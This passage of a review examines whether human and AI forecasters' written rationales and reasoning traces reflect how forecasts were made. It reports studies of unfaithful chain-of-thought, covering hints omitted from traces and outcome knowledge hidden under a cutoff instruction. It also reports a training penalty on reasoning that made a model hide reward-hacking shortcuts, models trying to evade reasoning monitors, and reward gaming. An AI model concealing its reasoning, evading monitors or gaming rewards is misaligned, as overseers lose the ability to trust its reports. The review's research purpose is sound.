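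Asking whether a rationale changed the reader's mind may produce better judgments than asking whether it follows a checklist. But the forecasters, questions and answer format also changed, so we can't tell from the data which difference mattered. The first tournament isn't enough to conclude that readers can't recognise a good explanation.

### Checking a model's causes after the event

*WORLDREASONER* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) checked whether language models had found the events and sources that turned out to matter, whereas the research on people scored how a rationale was written. Six models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, answered 120 questions whose outcomes were already known. They had to answer as if it were halfway through the period before each outcome, and their search tool returned only articles published before that date. To avoid counting answers a model might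 have remembered, the researchers excluded any answer to a question that had opened before the end of that model's training data, which left 525 answers.

In some settings, a model also had to draw a causal graph, with events as points and arrows showing how one led to another. The researchers then scored three things separately:

- Accuracy is the share of questions the model answered correctly.
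- Source precision is the share of the model's sources that also appear in a reference collection for the question, which another system assembled after the outcome.
- Key-event recall is the share of the five most important events that appear in the model's graph. A language model chose these five after the outcome, by rating how strongly each event had affected it. An event counts as found if the wording is similar and the dates are within seven days.

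| Setting | Accuracy | Source precision | Key-event recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither search nor graph | 58.7% | – | – |
| Graph only | 56.6% | – | 4.9% |
| Search only | 68.8% | 62.9% | – |
| Search and graph | 64.4% | 58.5% | 9.8% |

Search improved accuracy by about ten percentage points, but all six models with search were less accurate when they also had to build a graph. Their Brier scores were worse too, though the difference was negligible for GPT-5.4. Chi and colleagues suggest that the models still had trouble turning the causes in a graph into a probability. Their sources were also less relevant when they built graphs, so the extra task may have interfered with their research.

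A graph that doesn't improve forecasts could still help a reader tell which ones to trust. To test this, the researchers compared correct forecasts with incorrect ones.

| Setting and measure | Correct forecasts | Incorrect forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Graph only, key-event recall | 5.1% | 4.7% |
| Search only, source precision | 63.7% | 61.5% |
| Search and graph, key-event recall | 10.8% | 8.0% |
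| Search and graph, source precision | 62.6% | 48.0% |

When models worked from memory, correct forecasts came with barely better causal graphs than incorrect ones. When models could search, they recovered slightly more of the key events in correct forecasts than in incorrect ones. With five key events per question, the difference is one extra event for every seven forecasts.

The difference in sources is larger, but it varies by model. Gemini 3 Pro's source precision was 74.4% when its forecasts were right and 45.3% when they were wrong. DeepSeek V4 Flash had slightly better sources for its incorrect forecasts, though there were only 21 of them.

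Even the larger differences may not reflect better reasoning. Plenty of clear news coverage makes a question easier to answer and its important events and sources easier to find. The tournament study reduced this problem by comparing each forecast with the crowd's, but Chi and colleagues compared right and wrong answers across different questions.

Hindsight may exaggerate the link further. The system that chose the key events already had the outcome and picked events to explain it. A model that predicted the same outcome would naturally name some of the same events, even if its reasons were poor. Some of the key events may also have happened after the model had to answer, so a sound forecast could easily miss them. Key-event recall rose to 14.4% when the models answered one day before the outcome.

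The list of key events also contains errors. When people checked 492 events from the reference graphs, they approved 68% and rejected 23% as wrongly dated, invented or unsupported by the cited article. They could not decide on the rest.

These measures help identify where a forecasting system goes wrong, but nobody can calculate them until the outcome is known. Someone deciding whether to believe a forecast can see which events the model named, but not which of them will matter.

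### Reasoning scores at Prophet Arena

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) judged explanations more as a reader would. Its platform, Prophet Arena, takes questions from the prediction market Kalshi and gives every model the same news summaries and market prices. Claude Sonnet 4 scored the models' explanations from 1 to 5 on their choice of sources, the evidence they took from those sources, how they combined it, how they dealt with uncertainty, and how clearly the final probabilities followed. The scoring criteria did not include whether the forecast turned out to be right.

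The table sets the average reasoning scores beside the Brier scores, which come from a larger set of 1,367 events.

| Model | Reasoning score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 3.88 | 0.184 |
| o3 | 3.81 | 0.188 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.73 | 0.193 |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 3.73 | 0.187 |
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 3.61 | 0.188 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.57 | 0.197 |
| Grok 4 | 3.48 | 0.189 |
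| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.41 | 0.194 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.83 | 0.208 |
| GPT-4o | 2.79 | 0.198 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.68 | 0.219 |

The models with better explanations generally forecast better. The two columns have a correlation of −0.87, which is negative because lower Brier scores are better. The three models at the bottom account for much of that correlation. Among the other eight it is −0.61, which could fairly easily arise by chance with so few entries. Three of those eight are also versions of GPT-5.

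Yang and colleagues found that models differed most in how they combined evidence and, to a lesser extent, in how clearly their probabilities followed from it. The stronger models were nearly equal at choosing sources and extracting evidence. The researchers conclude that better reasoning separates the best forecasters from the rest. That is plausible, but a more capable model is likely to write better explanations and make better forecasts even if neither causes the other.

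People scored 170 of the explanations without seeing Claude's scores or the name of the model. Their scores differed from Claude's by an average of 0.42 points, which the researchers call close agreement. That is close for a five-point scale, but the average scores of the top eight models differ by only 0.47 points, so a single score can't reliably separate them.

The researchers also asked models for a more structured explanation and checked whether their forecasts improved. Changes in Brier score, where lower is better, ranged from −0.019 for Grok 4 to +0.014 for Llama 4 Scout, and the researchers regard them all as insignificant. As with the trained newcomers in the tournament, prompting for a better explanation did not reliably produce a better forecast.

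A model's average performance also doesn't show which of its individual forecasts to trust. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash received the same reports about a football match between Real Madrid and the Saudi club Al Hilal. GPT-4o gave Madrid a 70% chance of winning and a draw 20%, because Madrid had a new coach and its striker Kylian Mbappé might be absent. Gemini also mentioned Madrid's line-up problems but gave more weight to the injury to Al Hilal's top scorer, and put a Madrid win at 79% and a draw at 13%. Both explanations are sensible and mention most of the same facts. The forecasts differ because the models weighed those facts differently, and a reader can't check the weights from either explanation.

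Work on the benchmark TFRBench and the model TimeOmni-1 also found that better reasoning traces went with better results. But this link helps someone decide whether to trust a forecast only if they can judge the quality of the trace before the outcome is known.

### Comparing the evidence on people and models

The studies measured different things, so their figures can't be ranked against each other.

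| Explanations | Who or what scored them | Did the scoring use the outcome? | Link with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's, first tournament | GPT-4o and a fitted formula | Not for the forecast in question | 0.19 for forecasts, 0.51 for forecasters |
| People's, first tournament | Other forecasters | No | 0.07 for forecasts, 0.40 for forecasters |
| People's, second dataset | Readers | No | 0.19 for forecasts, 0.33 for forecasters |
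| Models', Chi and colleagues | Comparison with a reference graph | Yes | Key-event recall of 10.8% when right, 8.0% when wrong |
| Models', Yang and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | No | −0.87 between the averages of 11 entries |

Human forecasters' explanations are somewhat useful for judging how accurate their forecasts are. A vague or one-sided rationale is a fair reason to doubt a forecast, especially if it doesn't match the number given. A good rationale is a much weaker reason to trust one, because most of the difference in accuracy is between forecasts with the worst rationales and all the rest. Ten or more rationales from the same person are considerably more informative than one.

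Most of the evidence on language models concerns which model forecasts better, and accuracy scores measure that more directly. Chi and colleagues compared individual forecasts, but with measures that depend on the outcome. Neither they nor Yang and colleagues tested whether a reader could use one model's explanations to pick its more accurate forecasts in advance.

The result for people may not hold for models. The formula worked mainly by identifying poor explanations, and strong models may write too few of those for it to be useful. A model can produce facts, concrete detail and a mention of the deadline for almost any forecast, so these features may not separate its good forecasts from its bad ones. A probability that doesn't fit the argument given for it is probably a more useful warning sign, since polished writing alone doesn't fix the mismatch.

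## Whether a reasoning trace shows how the model reached its answer

When a probability doesn't fit the argument given for it, something other than the argument probably produced the number. More often the two fit well enough, and readers assume the stated reasons are the real ones. If they aren't, refuting them is no reason to change the forecast. Psychologists studied this problem in people long before language models existed.

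### What people know about their own reasons

In their 1977 paper *Telling More Than We Can Know*, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often can't observe the mental processes behind their judgments. In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of several pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, and shoppers tended to pick the one furthest to the right. None of them gave its position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about position, nearly all denied that it could have affected them.

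Nisbett and Wilson thought that people answer such questions with a general theory of why anyone would choose a pair of stockings. Outsiders who only read about some of the experiments guessed much the same reasons as the participants gave. The outsiders could not observe the participants' thoughts, so the participants may have given their reasons without observing their own thoughts either. On this view, people explain themselves correctly when their theory happens to fit. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) also cites research in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly altered.

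Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in 1980 that people report their thoughts more reliably while working on a problem, as de Groot's chess players did, than when explaining themselves afterwards. A reasoning trace resembles thinking aloud in that the model writes it before the answer.

Researchers have also asked experts how much weight they give each cue, then compared the answers with the weights in a linear model of the experts' judgments. In a 1971 review, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein concluded that judges tend to overstate the weight they give minor cues and understate their reliance on a few major ones. An admissions tutor might claim to weigh grades, tests and references about equally when the tutor's ratings depend almost entirely on grades. In 1972, Slovic and two colleagues found that more experienced stockbrokers described their own weights less accurately.

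But an expert whose stated weights differ from the fitted ones isn't necessarily wrong, because when cues are correlated, as grades and references are, quite different weights can reproduce the same ratings. Barbara Reilly and Michael Doherty later found that many people could pick out their own weights from a set that included other people's, so people may know more about how they judge than they can put into words.

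### Hints that the trace leaves out

The commonest test for language models resembles the stockings study. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), for instance, uses the hint that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is a particular option. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful trace should mention it. The usual measure is

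$$\text{acknowledgment rate} = \frac{\text{switches to the hinted answer with a trace that mentions the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted answer}}$$

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. As Young (2026) explains in *Lie to Me*, they suggested answers to models or arranged the sample questions so that the position of the right answers followed a pattern. The models' answers shifted to match, but their reasoning never mentioned the suggestion or the pattern.

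In 2025, Anthropic used six kinds of hint to test two models trained to reason at length. Young repeated the test with 498 questions on 12 open-weight models and found 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer.

| Study | Model | Acknowledgment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2025) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% |
| Anthropic (2025) | DeepSeek-R1 | 39% |
| Young | DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% |
| Young | Seed-1.6-Flash (lowest of 12) | 39.7% |
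| Young | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale (highest of 12) | 89.9% |

DeepSeek-R1's rate nearly doubled from one study to the other, so the figures can't be treated as fixed properties of the models. The rates depend partly on what counts as a mention. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways, the overall rates differed by as much as 12.9 percentage points.

Chance also affects the measured rate at which traces mention the hint. A model may switch to the hinted option by chance, and then the hint had no influence that the trace could mention. Suppose 100 answers switch to the hinted option, 20 of them by chance, and 40 of the traces mention the hint. The raw rate is 40%, but if all 40 mentions come from the 80 answers the hint influenced, the rate for those answers is 50%.

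Whether a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the kind of hint. Young describes a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If forecasting models behave similarly, they may be less likely to mention helpful information, such as a market price, than misleading information.

Young also searched for keywords that acknowledged the hints and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the answers that followed. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. A simpler possibility is that the answers are short and nobody asked the models to list their influences. Either way, someone who sees only the final explanation learns much less than someone who can read the trace.

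*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The professor's opinion might lead a model to look harder for arguments for that option, and those arguments might then produce the answer. The trace would omit the first cause but correctly report the later ones. A model can also mention a hint that had no effect on its reasoning. The hint test therefore measures only whether a trace mentions one known influence, so it is not a full test of faithfulness.

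### Cutting and altering the trace

Another approach is to change the trace and see whether the answer changes. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this with a large assistant model. They cut each trace short after each sentence in turn and had the model answer from what remained. If the model gives the same answer with no reasoning as with the full trace, the reasoning probably didn't produce the answer.

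The last column of the table gives the share of answers that differed from the original, averaged over all the places where the researchers cut the trace.

| Task | Accuracy without written reasoning | Accuracy with it | Answers changed by cutting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems | 28% | 43% | 44% |
| Logic questions | 42% | 43% | 26% |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects | 68% | 71% | 12% |
| Harder school science | 88% | 90% | 5% |
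| Easier school science | 96% | 96% | 2% |

The model depended most on its written reasoning in algebra, where it did badly without it. On easy science questions, it could already answer correctly without the reasoning, which had little effect. On logic questions, reasoning changed many of the answers but raised accuracy by only one point, much as it did for the forecasting model that Sarfati and colleagues tested.

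Lanham and colleagues also inserted a mistake into one sentence, let the model continue from there, and checked whether the final answer changed. In one algebra problem, they changed the share of TV owners with at least four TVs from 24% to 20%, and the model carried the error through to a wrong answer. The tasks ranked in nearly the same order as before. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar method to find which steps matter most, corrupting steps at different positions and deleting everything after them.

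Two further experiments indicate that, at least for this model, the benefit came from the meaning of the reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots gave the model the same room for computation but did not improve its accuracy. Paraphrasing the reasoning left performance about the same, so the model was apparently not storing useful information in its exact choice of words.

These tests can show that a model used its trace, but not that the trace is complete. A model might rely on every sentence in its trace but have chosen those sentences because of a hint it never mentions. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that a trace can also be accurate even if the model didn't use it, since the model may settle on an answer before it writes anything and then correctly describe how it got there. They also found that larger models depended less on their traces on most tasks, as we would expect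 if larger models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning.

A model's answer can depend more on its written reasoning when the model splits the question into smaller ones. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) reports that corrupting the written steps changed final answers much more often with this method than with ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

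### Predicting the answer to a changed question

A good account of how a model reaches its answer should also let a reader predict its answers in other cases. If a model's explanation for predicting a default is that a country's reserves are falling, the model should give a lower probability when reserves are rising and everything else is the same. If the probability doesn't change, reserves were not the reason. When Yanda Chen and colleagues tested explanations this way in 2023, they found that more plausible explanations were no better at predicting the model's other answers. Claude's stated rules for small tables fail the same kind of test, because they often contradicted the labels it gave.

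In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) had four small open-weight models estimate the chance that a company would go bankrupt, a borrower would repay a loan, or a finance worker's licence would lapse. In response to a separate prompt, the models labelled each feature's effect as positive, negative or neutral.

The researchers used SHAP to find the actual effects. This method replaces some of the values in a case with typical ones, records how the model's probability changes, and repeats this with different combinations to give each feature a share of the prediction. They then checked whether higher values of a feature tended to push the probability up or down, and counted the effect as neutral if the correlation was within 0.1 of zero.

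The stated and measured directions agreed for 27 of 47 features in the best model, Google's Gemma-2-9B. Its average agreement over the three tasks was 57.2%, compared with 33% for picking one of the three options at random. The worst model averaged 29.4%. Two models stated that a higher value of their most influential bankruptcy feature would raise the probability they gave, but it lowered that probability.

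AlMarri and colleagues suspect that the models judged each feature by the associations of words in its name, such as "cash" or "profit". If so, the models did what Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people do, which is to explain a particular decision using a general theory instead of knowledge of that decision. But the prompt asked what effect the feature would have "on the classification task", and a model could reasonably take that as a question about bankruptcy, not about its own behaviour. It might then describe correctly what causes bankruptcy but fail to use that knowledge when it predicts, which is a different fault from poor self-knowledge.

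The models also predicted badly, with an average AUROC between 0.53 and 0.64. Behaviour that is close to guessing is hard to describe correctly, so a stronger forecaster might describe itself better. The study compared only the direction of each effect, so a model could get every direction right and still be badly wrong about which features mattered most, the mistake Slovic and Lichtenstein thought people made.

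### Forecasts that use knowledge the trace leaves out

The closest test to real forecasting is in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which examined whether researchers could test models on past events by telling them to ignore what they knew. The researchers gave nine models 477 questions from Metaculus tournaments. Some of the events finished before any model's training data ended, so the models had probably read about the outcomes. The others finished after all the models' training data ended. The researchers told the models to use only information from before 1 January 2023, which was earlier than every outcome.

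If the instruction worked, the models would do equally well on both sets, provided the questions were equally hard. Forecasters on Metaculus found them about equally hard, with Brier scores of 0.232 on the earlier set and 0.243 on the later one. The models averaged 0.11 and 0.24. The instruction closed 48% of the models' gap between the two sets. The share was highest for business questions, at 91%, and lowest for politics, at 33%, perhaps because elections and wars get so much coverage.

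Comparing models whose training data end at different times allowed another check. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2 did better than GPT-5.1, scoring 0.136 against 0.204 (lower is better). DeepSeek's training data covered most or all of those months, while GPT-5.1's did not. On events after both models' training data ended, GPT-5.1 was slightly better. DeepSeek's earlier advantage therefore seems to have come from having the outcomes in its training data.

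The models' reasoning showed almost no sign of this. When they had to reason in writing under the same instruction, more than 98% of the traces contained no reference to anything after the cutoff date. GPT-4o checked the traces, and its verdicts matched human readers' on 94% of a sample of 36. The few traces that did refer to later events can't explain the models' advantage. Even if 2% of the forecasts had improved from 0.24 to a perfect 0, the average score would have changed by only about 0.005. The remaining gap was 0.067 for ordinary models and 0.097 for those trained to reason, even though the reasoning models' traces referred to later events slightly less often.

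One trace from Gemini 2.5 Flash openly used information from after the cutoff. It treated a new country joining NATO in 2023 as certain because the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had ratified the accession. Another model gave a 4% chance of a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by the start of 2024. Its trace mentioned a historical rate of 10% to 20% and nothing from after the cutoff. Li and colleagues think that traces like this one justify an outcome the model has already learned. They may be right, but a careful forecaster without that knowledge could also have said 4%. The evidence for hidden knowledge comes from scores over hundreds of questions, and nobody could establish it from this trace alone.

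The experiment also encouraged the omission, because the researchers had told the models not to use later information and a model could appear to comply by leaving it out of the text. Ordinary forecasting gives models no such reason to leave information out, and their training data can't include the outcome of an event that hasn't happened. The study still shows that a trace can look like a derivation from base rates when much of the forecast's accuracy comes from another source.

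### What happens when training penalises the trace

Developers can make reasoning traces less informative without meaning to. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google once accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way to earn a good grade in training without doing the task properly, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem.

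*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A rough calculation combines these figures. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, the model mentioned 89 and omitted 11. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end, of which it mentioned about 80 and omitted about 46. Counting suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while the model's behaviour got worse.

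In a similar run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline, though both runs were small and neither contributed to a model that Google released. Google cites these results as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

A forecasting developer could make the same mistake by rewarding traces for looking careful. Suppose a grader marks down any trace that mentions copying the market price. The easiest way for a model to avoid the penalty is to keep copying the price and stop mentioning it. Rewarding only the forecast's accuracy would not directly reward or penalize what the trace says, but it wouldn't guarantee that the trace shows how the model reached its forecast either. According to Young, Anthropic's 2025 study found that when training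 on outcomes taught models to exploit hints, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

### When a model has to write to solve the problem

Most of these tests use questions that a model can answer without writing anything. For example, a model can follow a professor's suggestion without mentioning it in the trace. The best defence of reasoning traces is that harder problems require the model to write out its work. A language model can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces the next token. If a problem needs more steps than that allows, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, which makes the trace part of the computation. The model could then hide those steps only by disguising them in text that looks like something else.

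Lanham and colleagues' algebra results were early support for this argument, and two studies from 2025 tested it more directly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, repeated the hint test with hints that models had to work out over several steps. The traces almost always showed that the models had used the hints. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked models to complete tasks without alerting a monitor that read their reasoning. When the tasks were hard enough to require written reasoning, the models struggled to avoid detection unless the researchers gave them substantial help.

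Google's accidental experiment also offers some support. Before the penalty took effect, the model's reasoning traces included nearly nine in ten of the shortcuts it used, although nobody had trained it to disclose them.

An incomplete trace can also be useful when there are many of them. Suppose a model always relies on a certain shortcut but mentions it only 25% of the time, the rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the hint test. If the omissions are independent, the chance that at least one of ten traces mentions it is

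$$1 - 0.75^{10} \approx 0.94$$

An auditor will therefore probably discover the habit by reading ten traces, but not by reading only one. The calculation fails if the model consistently omits one kind of influence from its traces, as DeepSeek-R1 did with helpful hints.

The argument from necessity has limits even for hard problems. It applies only to the steps a model has to write out, and more capable models have to write out fewer. Young also cites research in which language models' ordinary-looking reasoning contained hidden information. The paraphrasing test found no sign of this in 2023, but it covered only one model, much less capable than today's.

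### Which parts of a forecast need the trace

A model forecasting a public event has to search for yesterday's poll result, and it may need to write out a long calculation to average several polls. The log of these searches and calculations records what the system did, so it is much harder to fake than a description of its reasoning. A report can't have influenced the forecast if it came out after the training data ended and never appeared in the prompt or search results.

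The final step, from the evidence to a probability, needs much less writing. In Sarfati and colleagues' study, the immediate answers matched the final ones about two-thirds of the time. Li and colleagues found that under the cutoff instruction, asking the models to write out their reasoning barely changed their scores. Some individual answers did change, so the traces may have had some influence. But if a model can produce much the same forecast without a trace, the trace need not show how the model reached it.

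A reader also cannot check the step from evidence to probability as they would check a proof, because forecasting has no single correct way to make it. In mathematics, an invalid line shows that the argument fails, even if the model reached its answer some other way. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a model considered whether Israel and Lebanon would have a ceasefire by the start of 2025. It estimated a 70% chance of a deal and a 60% chance that the deal would hold, then multiplied them to get 42%. Its forecast was 45%, and the ceasefire happened. The multiplication is correct, but nothing in the trace establishes either input. With inputs of 85% and 80%, the same argument would have given 68% and seemed just as plausible.

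Wang describes a system that predicts well but uses a separate process to write a persuasive explanation afterward. To rule this out for a forecaster, a researcher could give a second model the forecaster's final probability and ask it to write reasons for it. If readers can't tell these reasons from the forecaster's own, the quality of the forecaster's reasons is no evidence that they produced the forecast.

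Even if the facts in a trace are correct, the trace may not show how the model reached its answer. Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, trained a small model to explain code and make claims that a program could check. The claims were correct, but the fluent prose around them described unrelated algorithms. A forecaster could similarly cite accurate polling figures in an argument that has little to do with the forecast probability.

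A reader who can run the model again can do a better test by changing the evidence. In the ceasefire case, they could remove the news that a deal was close and generate several new forecasts, to allow for random variation. If the probability stays near 45%, the news was not supporting the forecast in the way the trace indicated. If it drops sharply, the forecast did depend on the news, as the trace indicated, though 45% may still have been the wrong number.

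## What narrows the gap: feedback, training on outcomes and fixed procedures

People and models learn to give better probabilities mainly by finding out how their earlier forecasts turned out.

### Where experts learn to predict

In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, who studied the skilled intuition of firefighters, wrote a joint paper to establish where they disagreed. They agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough for the available cues to predict outcomes, and the expert must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. They also agreed that an expert's confidence doesn't show whether these conditions hold.

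The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls environments with such feedback "kind" and those with late, missing or distorted feedback "wicked". Larrick and Feiler point out that emergency doctors work in a partly wicked environment, because they see how a patient responds at first but often not what happens later. Hogarth's best-known example is an early twentieth-century doctor who predicted typhoid by feeling patients' tongues. His predictions kept coming true because he was infecting the patients with his unwashed hands.

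Shanteau's 1992 list of professions fits the two conditions fairly well. Weather forecasters, livestock judges, test pilots, chess masters and accountants performed well. Clinical psychologists, court judges, parole officers, recruiters and stockbrokers performed badly. Nurses, physicians and auditors did well at some tasks and badly at others.

In a 1977 study that Larrick and Feiler cite, it rained about 90% of the time when weather forecasters gave a 90% chance of rain. Weather forecasters make predictions every day and learn the result by the next day. A political expert who forecasts whether a regime will survive for ten years may get only a handful of results in a career, and people may still disagree about what those results mean.

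Experts need many results to notice that they are overconfident. If an expert's 90% forecasts come true only 70% of the time, there is still a 15% chance that at least nine of the first ten will come true, and the expert will see nothing wrong. The chance that at least 90 of the first 100 will come true is negligible. A weather forecaster could notice the problem within a year, but the political expert might never notice it.

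Even good feedback can't improve forecasts when there is nothing left to learn. Larrick and Feiler note that financial analysts can estimate what a company's shares should be worth but can't reliably predict how the price will change. Sports experts can estimate the margin of victory in a football game but can't consistently beat the betting line.

### The Good Judgment Project

Political forecasting is easier to learn when someone writes questions with deadlines and clear definitions, then scores every answer. The American intelligence community's forecasting tournament did this from 2011 to 2015. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers entered it with the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers and randomly assigned many of them to different experimental conditions.

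In one condition, forecasters took a course of about an hour on base rates, averaging estimates and common biases. Chang, Chen, Mellers and Tetlock reported in 2016 that the course improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% in each of the four years. An effect this small could easily have gone undetected in Karvetski and colleagues' comparison of newcomers.

Working in teams helped more. In their 2015 book *Superforecasting*, Tetlock and Gardner report that teams were 23% more accurate than individuals in the first year. The project then grouped the top 2% of forecasters into teams, and they became about 50% more accurate in the second year. If their earlier success had been just luck, their scores should have got worse. But the 50% improvement can't be attributed to selection alone, because the forecasters weren't randomly assigned to these teams and also gained better teammates and a title to live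 up to.

### Training a language model on outcomes

A language model is first trained to predict text, and much of the text about an event is written by people who already know how it ended. A history of a bank failure describes the warning signs but seldom mentions the banks that had the same signs and survived. A model can predict such text very well without learning how often banks with those signs fail.

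Developers can instead reward the probability itself. Mantic's *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, from March 2026, describes how the company, which builds AI forecasters, did this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI:

1. Software generated about 10,000 questions on whether an event would happen by a given date. The answers were known to the developers, but the events came after the model's training data ended.
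2. Research agents collected background on each question and summarised it in a prompt.
3. The model reasoned in writing and described several scenarios for when the event might happen, with a weight for each. Software combined these into a probability that it would happen before the deadline.
4. The model made eight attempts at each question, and each attempt received a Brier score.
5. An algorithm compared each score with the average for the eight. It made the text of better attempts more probable and the text of worse ones less probable.

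As an example of the last step, suppose four attempts give probabilities of 10%, 20%, 40% and 50% to an event that doesn't happen. Their squared errors are 0.01, 0.04, 0.16 and 0.25, which average 0.115. The algorithm strengthens the first two attempts, whose errors are below average, and weakens the others, especially the last. If the event's true probability was 40%, this update went in the wrong direction. But 40% of such events do happen, and then the higher forecasts score better. Over thousands of questions, forecasting the true probability gives the best average score.

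Mantic tested the model on a Metaculus tournament, using a score that depends on *q*, the probability given to whatever actually happened:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times (1 + \log_2 q)$$

A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0, and one with perfect foresight scores 100. Training raised the model's average from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general models tested, including Gemini 3 Pro. The geometric mean of *q*, the probability it gave to the true outcome, rose from about 65% to 69%. Giving every event an 18.8% chance, the rate at which similar questions had resolved "yes" in the previous tournament, scored 22.3. That is almost half the trained model's score, and it requires no knowledge of any individual question.

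*Narrow Decision Models* (2026) explains that rewarding a model only for choosing the right answer should make it overconfident. A model that estimates a 60% chance of "yes" is equally likely to be rewarded whether it states 60% or 99%, so the reward does not train it to state 60%.

Even with the right score, a common step in the training algorithm can distort the model's probabilities. Many developers, though not Mantic, divide the differences between attempts' scores by their spread to put all questions on the same scale. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this changes the probability the model learns to give. When an unlikely event doesn't happen, attempts that give probabilities near 10% all score nearly the same, and the division exaggerates the tiny differences between them. According to the paper's formula, a model that correctly gives about 10% would be pushed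 towards roughly 1%. In the paper's experiments, the division made the probabilities worse but barely affected how often the model's top choice was correct.

### What the training improves

Training on outcomes has improved the forecasts of several models. In *Future-as-Label* (2026), Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, on 5,120 questions generated from news. On 293 Metaculus questions from a later period, its Brier score improved from 0.247, about the score from always answering 50%, to 0.179. Its average calibration error fell from 22 percentage points to 10. A Qwen3 model seven times larger scored 0.211 without this training. These gains are much larger than the 5% to 10% that *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports for earlier attempts, although a weak starting model leaves more room to improve.

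A forecaster might improve by finding better evidence or by drawing better probabilities from it. Ye and colleagues separated these two effects. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, another open-weight model, to search for news and forecast, then saved the articles found by the trained and untrained versions. Each version then made forecasts from both sets of articles, without searching. The Brier scores below use the 0-to-2 scale.

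| Who forecast | Untrained model's articles | Trained model's articles | No articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.702 | 0.686 | 0.801 |
| Trained model | 0.642 | 0.628 | 0.765 |

Better articles improved the scores by about 0.015, while better use of the same articles improved them by about 0.06. More than half of the second gain (0.035) appeared without articles, so the model had partly learned more sensible default probabilities. This is good evidence that, at least for this model, the main weakness was turning information into a probability.

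*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) reports that training also cut another model's searches from 3.8 to 2.25 per attempt, while its calibration improved by 30% to 40%. The trained model roughly tied with Claude Opus 4.5 on 265 questions, at about 5% of the cost.

Models, like people, need clear feedback. *Curating the Future* reports that training on questions generated from news made forecasts worse until the researchers removed the unsuitable questions. Earlier feedback also helps. Ye and colleagues got better results when the model forecast each event on several dates instead of one, with the largest improvement in forecasts made more than two weeks before the outcome. Training on several dates provided more examples, but both versions had the same number of training updates.

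### Whether the explanation improves too

Rewarding a model for a good forecast makes it more likely to produce all the text that led to the forecast, including any bad reasons. The model can also get the reward without writing any reasons. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, warn that rewarding a model for a single outcome can teach it to rationalise that outcome.

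*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, for example, describes models that were rewarded for picking the better of two research ideas and using the right format. Partway through training, one version stopped writing any reasoning but continued to earn rewards. When the researchers penalised short answers, it repeated three or four sentences before answering, and its accuracy was 72.7%. Another version justified its choices by saying that one idea was "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates.

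A third version first learned from 170 example explanations, and its reasoning stayed coherent. It scored 71.4% on the main test, while a model trained to answer without reasoning scored highest, at 77.1%. Versions trained to reason did slightly better than that model on ideas from other fields.

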